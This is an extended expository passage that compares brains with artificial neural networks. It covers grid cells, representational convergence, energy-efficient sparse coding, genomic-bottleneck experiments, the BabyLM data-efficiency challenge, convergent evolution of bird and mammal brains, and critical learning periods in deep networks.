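Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration and varied the choices that modellers usually make. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres. Few had even one unit that looked like a grid cell, although the researchers favoured settings that had produced grids before.

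The form in which a network had to report its position made the difference. Grids did not appear when it reported coordinates, or the activity of place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. They appeared when the modeller gave each simulated place cell a peak of activity with a trough around it, made by subtracting a wide bell from a narrow one. The strength of a repeating pattern with spatial frequency k then depends on

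f̃(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2),

where α and σ are the height and width of the narrow bell (E) and the wide one (I). Without the second term, f̃ is largest at k = 0, which means uniform activity and no pattern. With suitable values of the second term, the maximum moves to some k above zero, and a lattice with that spacing can grow.

Real place cells have no such trough, and they vary in the size and number of the areas where they fire. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells this variety, the networks estimated position as well as before but did not form grids. The width of the chosen peak also set the grid spacing, and nearly every network had only one module. In one series of earlier papers, the code used a different target from the one in the text, and grids did not form with the target in the text. Other modellers had already argued that the hexagonal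 patterns of Banino and colleagues were indistinguishable from smoothed noise.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020) defend the opposite view in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*. They obtained grid-like units in several kinds of network, some of them trained on non-spatial tasks. But they did so "under a proper setting of training parameters", and the role of those settings is the point in dispute. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews later models with a clearer result. Training a network to encode position efficiently produces hexagonal patterns, and also training it on path integration aligns their axes. Yet none of the trained models it covers has reproduced the mechanism that older, hand-built models use to shift the pattern as the animal moves. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin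 of Grid Cells*, concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Learning to navigate is therefore not enough to produce grid cells in an artificial network. An additional constraint on how the network represents position may be enough, but modellers already knew that rats have grid cells when they looked for one.

### Do networks and brains converge?

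Huh and colleagues make a much broader claim, that capable networks of all kinds are approaching the same representation of the world. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so one can ask which other inputs lie closest to it. To compare networks A and B, one finds the k nearest neighbours of every input i in each, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and averages the overlap over all n inputs:

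m = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision networks represented as similar. The researchers' explanation is that few representations can serve many tasks, and large networks are more likely to find one. By this reasoning, brains should arrive at similar representations because they face the same tasks.

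The best match between pictures and text scored only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. This means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten neighbours. By a formula in Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of pictures. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 pictures, that is about 0.01. The match was therefore well above chance, but the representations were still far from identical.

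Gröger and colleagues also found that some other measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks provide more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above the level these shuffled scores set. With this correction, the correlation between the score and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole layout of the representations, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

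Even this may overstate the similarity. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more pictures and found that the match collapses unless k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, grows in proportion. It also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models. The collapse is compatible with the earlier match, because a cat's nearest neighbours among a thousand varied pictures may be other animals, which networks can agree on by sorting coarsely, whereas among millions they would be nearly identical cats. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does not show that two networks represent the same reality, and that some of the similarity may be accidental.

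These networks also don't provide independent evidence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that suit the available chips. The networks also train on pictures and text that people made. To separate such influences, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compared eight versions of one vision network with recordings of human brain activity. The versions were trained from scratch and differed in size, amount of training and kind of image, with one trained on pictures of cells. Gröger and colleagues cite the paper among work that attributes convergence to shared data, scale and training objectives. Shared data could make networks resemble people even if there is no general law of intelligence.

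Limited energy could also lead brains and machines to represent the world differently. Huh and colleagues suggest that a specialised system with little energy might do better with shortcuts than with a general representation of reality. In response, *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) presents a theorem under which varied tasks can produce a shared representation even when energy is limited.

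*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out what the hypothesis predicts about brains. If brains and models approach the same representation, whatever moves models towards it, such as greater size or a wider range of tasks, should also bring them closer to recorded brain activity. For vision, this prediction held for some years and then failed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the responses less well.

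The decline also appeared with a second set of recordings and several hundred other networks. Of these, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, released in 2023, matched the monkey neurons no better than a small network from 2019. In a third comparison, people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. The most accurate networks relied on increasingly different parts, including backgrounds and watermarks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the match with monkey neurons improved, but this likeness came from training on human judgements and did not arise independently.

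These neural scores need some caution because they come from fitting a network's activity to that of neurons. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that, on one such score, path-integrating networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as another mouse's activity did, although the networks had few grid cells. They suspect that networks with more varied activity score higher simply because they give the fitting procedure more to work with. The comparison of marked pictures doesn't rely on such a fit, and it also shows the best networks becoming less like people.

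### What the resemblances allow one to forecast

Edge filters are the easiest of these features to predict. A network trained on ordinary photographs will very probably develop them, whatever chips it runs on, because the photographs contain edges. Training only on text gives a network no such reason to develop them. It is harder to predict whether a system will use prediction errors. A system that learns from delayed rewards can use δ, but its developers decide whether to include it, and predicting the next word, which takes up most of a language model's training, involves no reward.

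For everything else, Schaeffer and colleagues sensibly suggest expecting brains and networks to share the representations that a task requires. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs, for example, must somehow represent round red objects. But how the work is divided among single neurons depends on energy, the number of neurons and the accidents of evolution, or, in a network, on the accidents of training. So we can expect single units to match only where the task leaves almost no alternative.

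These similarities do not imply that networks have motives like those of animals. The same formula may describe how a network and a monkey learn from reward, but it does not follow that the network wants the reward or anything else.

Biologists also cannot predict that a network will fail just because it is unlike a brain. The 111 networks that equal human accuracy at recognising objects are further evidence against Zador's view that a machine must be built like a brain. The differences do allow biologists to predict unusual mistakes. A network that recognises an object by the watermark on the picture will make mistakes when the watermark is missing, a change that most people would not notice.

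## Which findings reflect metabolism, growth and short lives?

Edge filters don't depend on metabolism, but other features of brains may exist only because an animal has to feed its brain, grow it from one cell and use it before dying. By the binding-constraint test, the best design without such a limit should lack the feature, and a machine under a similar limit should have it. Energy is the limit with the most exact theory.

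### Why most neurons are silent

After firing, a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds before it can fire again. *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina* estimates from this that a neuron would send the most information by firing about 100 times a second, half its maximum rate. Most neurons fire far less often. In 1969 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow described a tendency for each successive stage of a nervous system to represent the same thing with less firing, which he called the "economy of impulses". Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, proposed judging a neural code by the energy its firing uses as well as by how much it can represent. By that measure, the code that can represent the most is generally not the best one.

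To see why, start with a neuron that pays nothing for its signals. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. A neuron that is active in a share p of all moments therefore conveys, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits per moment. A neuron that always fires conveys nothing, and neither does one that never fires, because the receiver already knows what is coming. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = ½.

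Now suppose that a silent neuron uses 1 unit of energy per moment and an active one uses r units. The average cost is (1−p) + rp, and an economical animal wants the largest possible value of H(p) divided by that cost. Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, derived a condition that makes the answer easy to find. If the channel has no noise, the most economical code is the one in which each signal carries information in proportion to its energy cost. Firing costs r times as much as silence, so it has to carry r times as much information:

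−log p = r × [−log(1−p)], which gives **(1−p)^r = p**.

| Cost of firing relative to silence (r) | Best active share (p) | Information per neuron per moment | Information per unit of energy, compared with p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 bit | the same |
| 10 | about 16% | 0.65 bit | 1.4 times as much |
| 100 | about 3% | 0.21 bit | 2.5 times as much |

The saving requires extra neurons. At r = 100, an animal needs nearly five sparsely firing neurons to convey what one could convey by firing half the time, but the five together use only about 40% of the energy.

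The formula applies to an animal that can take its time. Balasubramanian and colleagues contrast looking around at leisure with a cheetah's pursuit of a gazelle, where information is worth little if it arrives late. The cheetah should get as much information per second as its power supply allows, and the more power it has, the closer its neurons should come to firing half the time. With r = 10, they reach that point at an average energy use of 5.5 units. Above that, energy no longer limits how much information they can send.

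Real neurons are noisy, and noise changes the best code so much that researchers have to compute that code numerically. *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina* describes such a calculation for the cells that send signals from the eye to the brain. These cells fire in short bursts. The researchers measured the noise by presenting the same stimulus repeatedly, and estimated the energy used by a burst by simulating the electric currents in the cell. From these two quantities they calculated how often bursts of each size should occur, and the prediction agreed with what the cells did. This is good evidence that saving energy explains the pattern of bursts, because the researchers estimated energy use separately from that pattern. The evidence is weaker for the cortex, where *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* calls sparse coding an unconfirmed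 hypothesis.

A standard AI chip multiplies whole tables of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes it as long as multiplying by any other number. For such a chip r is close to 1, so under the formula there is no advantage in keeping units silent. Engineers made inactive parts use less computation by switching off larger pieces. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers are divided into many separate blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The chip skips the multiplications for the other blocks. Many large language models now work this way, which lets developers enlarge a model without a matching increase in the computation per token. The idle blocks still take up memory, much as a silent neuron still uses energy.

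So a similar constraint has led to a similar solution, but the resemblance is loose. Engineers choose the active share by trial and error to save computation, whereas Levy and Baxter's neurons save energy on signals. Mixture-of-experts models therefore support the general principle that a large system should use only a small part of itself at once if activity takes a lot of resources. They don't test the equation (1−p)^r = p, which should hold for any noiseless device that uses more energy to send a signal than to stay silent. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that their theory applies equally to mobile phones, which have limited battery power.

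### A genome too small to list the wiring

Brains are limited by their constant need for energy. Growth adds another limit, called the genomic bottleneck, because the human genome is too small to list the human brain's connections. More DNA would not remove this limit. The marbled lungfish's genome is over 40 times as large as ours, but even a genome that size would be about 15,000 times too small.

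Zador draws a different conclusion from the lungfish. Since the human genome could have been much larger, its small size might be "a feature rather than a bug", because it could prevent overfitting, where a system fits its examples so closely that it fails on new ones. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the numbers lie on a straight line. A formula with five adjustable parameters can fit the same four numbers and continue with 42, or any other number. Restricting the formula to straight lines leaves only 10. A small genome might restrict evolution in the same way, by leaving room only for wiring rules general enough to use repeatedly. Zador's example is that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, though they handle very different signals.

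Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea by giving an artificial network a genome. They began with a network of 636,010 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, and gave each of its units a ten-digit binary label. The genome was a second network, which took the labels of two units and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. It had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the first. The researchers trained the large network briefly on digits, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, used the small one to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

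A genome far too small to list a network's wiring can still specify much of its skill. Before any further training, the large network recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 10% for a network with random weights and 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, it still recognised 79%. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the genome had specified which connections should be strong, not just a good overall mix of strengths. On colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, and full training gave 89%. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500 times played nearly as well in its first games as a fully trained one.

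Results are mixed on whether the compression also improves learning. Zador proposed in 2019 that the bottleneck might lead to networks that learn rapidly. In the test with photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved along the same curve as networks that began from random weights. A genome for recognising digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. A genome for recognising animals and vehicles cut the training needed for photographs of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying all the weights directly helped just as much. The compressed version did better than a direct copy when the researchers transferred only the early layers. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy.

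The best result for the bottleneck came from a simulated cheetah that earns reward by moving forward. Ordinary training often led it to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks built from a genome only 4.9 times smaller than the network itself ran normally. The researchers then raised gravity by 50%. Both kinds of network did badly at first, but those built from the genome recovered much sooner, because the directly copied ones had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

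In constrained optimisation, removing a limit can never lower the best score available, but this result involves two scores. Training maximised the reward under normal gravity, and the researchers then measured the reward under stronger gravity. A limit that does nothing for the first score, or even reduces it, can still raise the second. Anyone who applies the binding-constraint test to a learning system therefore has to use its performance where it will work, which may differ from its performance in training.

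*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) draws on such results to argue more broadly that compression through a genome keeps only the most general features of a solution, and so filters out "alien errors", the bizarre mistakes of systems that fit their training too closely. The cheetah result supports this, but the failure with clothes shows that a compressed solution can still be narrow. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that weights from an artificial genome kept a simple structure as the researchers added harder tasks, while directly trained weights became much more complex in the parts that had learned the latest tasks. This simplicity may help a network generalise, but it is not itself generalisation.

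AI developers can copy a model's weights, so what it has learned doesn't have to pass through a genomic bottleneck. Even Shuvaev and colleagues used a similar shortcut when they fed what the large network had learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The genomic bottleneck therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to start from general rules and learn the details for itself. A developer can impose a bottleneck to discourage overfitting, but can also remove it at any time or try another remedy if it doesn't work.

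### Short lives and separate brains

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) extends this kind of explanation from brain wiring to human thought in general. Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, asks which problems human minds have to solve and traces much of what people consider intelligent to three limits: people have little time, a fixed amount of computing power, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

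People can learn only from what they experience in a lifetime, and even a long life lasts less than a million hours. To survive, they also had to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from far fewer than thousands of examples. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens. Griffiths calculates that a person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. People therefore depend on *inductive bias*, which is everything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. AI developers usually find it easier to collect more data than to design a better bias.

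The length of a life also affects how long it is worth exploring. Someone on their last evening in a town should go back to the best restaurant they have found, while someone who has just moved there should try a few new ones, since they can return to a good one for years. By this reasoning, a longer life justifies a longer period of exploration, which Griffiths cites as a possible explanation of human childhood. A language model has no natural lifespan to determine how long it should explore, so its developers decide when to end training and put it to use.

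Limited computing power gives people a reason to break problems into parts. From any position, a Rubik's cube is at most 20 moves from its solution, and a computer can look the shortest route up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They complete one side first and then work through further subgoals, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences that would fit in a short booklet. Griffiths describes the trade-off with a formula in which a thinker chooses the computations c that maximise

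maxₐ E_c[u(a)] − cost(c),

where E_c[u(a)] is how good action a appears after those computations. If thinking costs nothing, there is never a reason to stop early or to settle for a subgoal. Go experts have found the play of some programs alien for this reason. A program may choose a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning many moves later, without any intermediate aim that a person could recognise.

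The third limit explains why people rely on teaching, language and institutions such as scientific journals to pass on knowledge, since they can't copy it directly. Griffiths remarks that a tiger eating an intelligent system might not matter much if the system could first send its data to another copy of itself.

He concludes that AI without these limits may lack the corresponding traits but would still be intelligent. His account of time has held up well, since developers still train language models on far more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime. The evidence on computation is less clear. AI agents divide long jobs into steps, and their computing power is limited too, though much less than a person's, because no computer can search every sequence of keystrokes that might produce a working program. That limit could explain why they work in steps, but so could their training on the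 writing of people who work that way, and the agents' behaviour alone doesn't show which is responsible.

Griffiths also explains where human inductive biases could come from. In *metalearning*, or learning to learn, an outer loop of training adjusts the starting point of an inner loop. A well-known method looks for starting weights θ that minimise

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

where Lₜ is the error on task t and α is the size of a learning step. The expression in brackets is what the weights become after one step of learning on that task. The method doesn't ask θ to be good at any task, only to become good quickly at each of them. Griffiths, like Zador, compares the outer loop to evolution, and he adds that it is worth having only if each learner gets little data.

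### Learning language from a child's share of words

If short lives explain why people learn from so little, what happens when a language model gets no more words than a child? *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023 and is now in its fourth edition, invites researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), reading a thousand-word article ten times counts as ten thousand words of exposure, and total exposure may not exceed 100 million words in the smaller track or a billion in the larger.

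The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults score close to 90%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared models from several years of this research. The best of them, the 2024 winner GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million.

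Newer models have not overtaken it. On 6 May 2026 the best English score in the contest's 100-million-word track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The limit on repetition may be part of the reason. The 2024 contest had no such limit, and Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that extra passes through the data improved results that year. Extra computation can evidently make up for some missing data. The standard tracks limit entrants to roughly the number of words a child encounters, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they still don't restrict the amount of computation as such.

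Scores on BLiMP also hide a weakness in forming questions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. The simpler rule of moving the first "is" produces "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that small GPT-2-type models did hardly better than chance at forming questions, regardless of which text they trained on or how much, up to 100 million words. Models trained at this scale mostly favour rules about word order over rules about sentence structure, though a winner of the first contest weakly favoured structural rules.

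The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little evidence to learn such rules from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. Some researchers say the success of language models refutes this. Bazin and colleagues answer that the BabyLM results don't support that conclusion, because the models that learn the grammar were trained on far more language than any child encounters. They add that the results don't prove Chomsky right either, because a better design without any built-in grammar might succeed where existing designs have failed.

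The comparison with children is rough. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has more exposure than a child, who hears each sentence once, but a child also sees, touches and answers back, which a word count leaves out. The contest's organisers have tried to add some of this. The image track drew only one submission in 2025, which did worse than the organisers' own models, perhaps because of how the organisers had prepared the images. Another track that year let a larger model act as teacher. The teacher could write text or give marks, but the student had no access to its weights, internal activity or probabilities. This rule in effect imposes Griffiths's third limit on machines that don't naturally have it. In the winning entry, a Llama model marked the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues found that teaching was not yet as effective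 as training on text that people had written.

Making the text more childlike has not reliably helped. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Entrants in the BabyLM contests have repeatedly tried presenting easy sentences before hard ones, with no consistent gain. After two contests, a participant writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* was more hopeful, arguing that ideas from how children learn can improve models. Results from the third contest narrow down which ideas help, since the most effective entries changed the network's architecture or training objective. One winner, for instance, concentrated on the words it found hardest to predict.

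These results are what one would expect from Griffiths's argument. When the data are fixed, a learner can improve only through its inductive bias, which engineers can build in mainly through the architecture and training objective. The results also fit his suggestion that evolution gave children much of their inductive bias before they were born, which a machine does not gain by being limited to a child's amount of data.

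The figure of thousands of times more data than a person needs applies to training an AI model from scratch. Once trained, a large language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not do this reliably, and cite earlier research in which the internal circuits for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Extensive training thus appears to produce a model that learns quickly, much as evolution produced people who do.

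### Are the limits worth copying?

Some neuroscientists think the brain's limits also have benefits. In *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, Danyal Akarca starts from the early neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's principle that nervous systems economise on material, space and time. Akarca argues that animals that use energy well are more likely to survive, so evolution often produces highly efficient and surprising solutions to problems of learning, memory and decision-making. He thinks this balance between resources used and benefits gained "is not really reflected in modern AI models".

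Mixture-of-experts models show that developers do economize on some resources, although the brain still runs on only twenty watts. A harder problem for Akarca is that whether a solution is efficient depends on which resources are limited. The booklet of sequences is an excellent way for someone with a human memory to solve a Rubik's cube. A computer that already stores the table of shortest routes would gain nothing from the booklet, and would take more than twice as many moves if it used it.

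His argument is stronger where a limit improves the solution. The simulated cheetah is the clearest example, since compression led it to a gait that also worked better when gravity changed. BabyLM shows why one can't count on this. A limit rules out some designs, but a good one still has to be found among the rest. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years under limits on energy, genome size and lifespan. An engineer who imposes the same limits on a machine still has to search for a good design or copy one that evolution found.

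The effort makes most sense for machines that can't escape the limits. BabyBabelLM is a collection of child-appropriate text in more than 45 languages. The target was 100 million words per language, but it was lowered to one million where little text was available, so a model for a language with that little text has to learn from less than a child hears. Software that adapts to a new user also has to learn quickly, before the user gives up on it. Griffiths's example is a space probe, which has little power, a slow connection to Earth and nobody nearby to help. Its radio uses much more energy when sending than when silent, so its designers would have reason to make it send few signals and make each one informative, as with Levy and Baxter's neurons.

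## How can one tell a universal feature from a biological one?

Before copying a feature of the brain, or predicting that machines will develop it, one has to know whether it comes from learning itself or from an animal's way of life. The binding-constraint test relies on imagining what would happen without a particular limit, so its answer can be wrong, but two kinds of evidence can check it. Clever animals seem to have evolved more than once, so biologists can look for the features that appeared every time. Engineers can also build a learning system without the suspected biological cause and see whether the feature still appears.

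### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, says a bird with a 10-gram brain performs about as well as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Early twentieth-century anatomists thought birds acted largely by reflex, because mammals reason with the neocortex, an outer sheet of six layers of neurons, and birds have only clusters of neurons with no obvious order. They mistook one arrangement of neurons for a requirement of intelligence, much as LeConte mistook muscle for the best possible engine.

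Birds count as a separate case only if they did not inherit their intelligence from the ancestor they share with mammals, a lizard-like creature that lived 320 million years ago. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found circuits in bird brains that resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from that ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the bird structure and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. He concluded that they evolved separately.

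Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues followed the growth of a sensory circuit in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. Another combines the signals, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The researchers injected embryos with a substance that dividing cells build into their DNA, which let them identify neurons born around the time of injection. In the chick circuit that Karten had likened to the neocortex, the receiving neurons are born first, whereas in the mouse other neurons are born before them. The chick circuit also grows from a region that in mammals mostly produces parts of the amygdala and the cortex for smell. By contrast,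 the same method had shown that the circuits of the cerebellum form in a closely conserved order across species, as expected of an inherited structure.

The cells differ too. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds and the other animals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, but their types of excitatory neuron have diverged outside the hippocampal regions. Bastienne Zaremba, who worked on the study, told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types."

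The evidence for separate origins is good but not conclusive. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that they cannot definitively rule out an inherited circuit whose development changed later, though they think it less likely. The third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these structures develop. Among experts who welcomed the results, Maria Tosches of Columbia University sides with Puelles, while Güntürkün thinks the findings better reflect Karten's ideas. The circuits in question process sensory information, so anyone who concludes that planning and tool use evolved twice has to assume that these abilities depend on the parts that evolved twice.

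In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but both made their wings from a forelimb that their common ancestor already had. Brains also reuse old parts. Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) describes the argument from Tosches's laboratory that the mammalian cortex came from ancient cell types with altered genetic programmes, and *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* also stresses how deeply vertebrates share their cell types. Birds and mammals are therefore only partly independent evidence that a feature is universal, and a feature that comes from their shared parts counts as one case rather than two.

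Octopuses are a much more independent case. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Octopuses escape from tanks, unscrew jars and carry shells as shields, with brains that resemble ours only in being made of neurons.

### What repeated evolution leaves open

A feature that one of these animals lacks is more informative than a feature they all have, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Crows count and use tools without a six-layered cortex, so neither ability requires one, and a biologist has no reason to demand one of a machine. Comparing animals that evolved the same ability separately is therefore a good way to identify traits caused by historical accident, one of the three causes, at least when the accident happened after the lineages split.

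Comparing species works much less well on constraints. Crows, chimpanzees and octopuses all feed their brains, grow from a single cell, die, and descend from ancestors that reproduced. Suppose biologists found that most neurons are silent most of the time in all three. That might be the best way to represent the world, but Levy and Baxter's theory predicts the same result because every signal uses energy that the animal must get from food. Adding more species would not separate the two explanations, since this is true of all of them. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest that bird and mammal circuits are alike because the species evolved under the same physical rules and "optimization constraints". A computer is subject to the same physics but may not be under the same constraints.

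The neuroscientist Bradley Colquitt hopes that studying octopuses could help identify any constraints on intelligence that hold across all animal species. Finding them would be a major discovery about animals, but applying them to machines would still require a bridge premise linking the two.

Comparing animals can show whether an ability depends on a constraint if that constraint varies enough among them. Most octopuses live only a year or two and get no parental care after hatching, yet octopuses can open jars, so that ability requires neither a long life nor a protected childhood. But all animals need energy and have ancestors that reproduced, so finding out what happens without those constraints requires studying something other than an animal.

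### Blurred vision in a network

Critical periods are a good case for this kind of experiment because biologists suspect a specific cause. If surgeons remove a baby's cataract too late, the child may never see well with that eye, however much practice follows. The usual explanation is that chemical signals in the brain, which artificial networks lack, open and close a window of *plasticity*, the readiness of connections to change.

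Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract in a neural network that was learning to sort small photographs, 32 pixels square, into categories. For the first part of training, they shrank each picture to 8 pixels square and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on clear pictures for 160 more epochs, or passes through the data, so that it saw as many clear pictures as a network trained without the blur. The network recovered well if they removed the blur within about 40 to 60 epochs. If they removed it later, the final error was up to three times as high.

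They also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and late blur did little or nothing. The damage had followed a similar curve in kittens that lost the use of one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages. Image defects other than blur affected the network differently.

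| Defect early in training | Lasting harm to the network | Comparable finding in people or animals |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Severe | Cataracts in infancy |
| Random noise instead of pictures | Milder than blur | Cats raised in the dark suffer less severe effects, and their critical period can last longer |
| Upside-down pictures | Almost none | Adults adapt to an inverted view of the world |
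| Shuffled category labels | Almost none | None given |

Noise does less harm than blur because the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, whereas from blur it learns that they contain no fine detail. Turning a photograph upside down keeps all the detail.

The main experiment had a built-in schedule that might have caused the critical period. Engineers often shrink the steps of gradient descent as training goes on, and here each epoch's steps were 3% smaller than the last. By epoch 60 they were about a sixth of their original size (0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16), so a network that saw clear pictures only from then on could change less, much like a maturing brain. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with steps of constant size. The critical period lasted longer but did not go away. It also appeared with another training method and in two other kinds of network.

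How strongly a network's outputs depend on its weights may explain why blurred pictures do lasting harm only early in training. If every weight changes slightly, by the amounts listed in δw, the network's predictions change roughly in proportion to δw·Fδw, where F is a table called the Fisher information. The total of F's diagonal entries rose steeply early in training and then fell, even while accuracy was still improving. The harm done by blur rose and fell with this total. A network trained on blurred pictures came to rely on its upper layers, and if the blur lasted too long, the middle layers never developed properly. The match is only a correlation, but it offers an explanation that doesn't depend on chemistry. Early training would determine which layers the network relies on, and later training would mostly refine that arrangement.

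### Two eyes and one shared layer

A simpler network shows how early experience can have this power. Let x₁ and x₂ be the signals from two eyes, uncorrelated and scaled to the same variance, and let the network have a single layer, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Gradient descent then changes w₁ in proportion to

c₁ − w₁,

where c₁ measures how closely x₁ goes with the right answer. The other eye does not come into it, so covering that eye has no effect on what the network learns from this one. Now add a layer, so that the output is v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂). Gradient descent changes u₁ in proportion to

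v(c₁ − vu₁),

and the weight v depends on both eyes. What happens to one eye now affects how fast the network learns from the other.

In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) worked out that the effect is temporary in larger linear networks, which still reach the best solution with enough training. Networks with the usual non-linear units did not recover. The researchers sent the two halves of each picture through separate pathways and blurred one half early in training. If the blur lasted long enough, units near the output responded only to the other pathway, even after 180 epochs of clear pictures. Neurons in animals that grew up with one eye impaired behave similarly.

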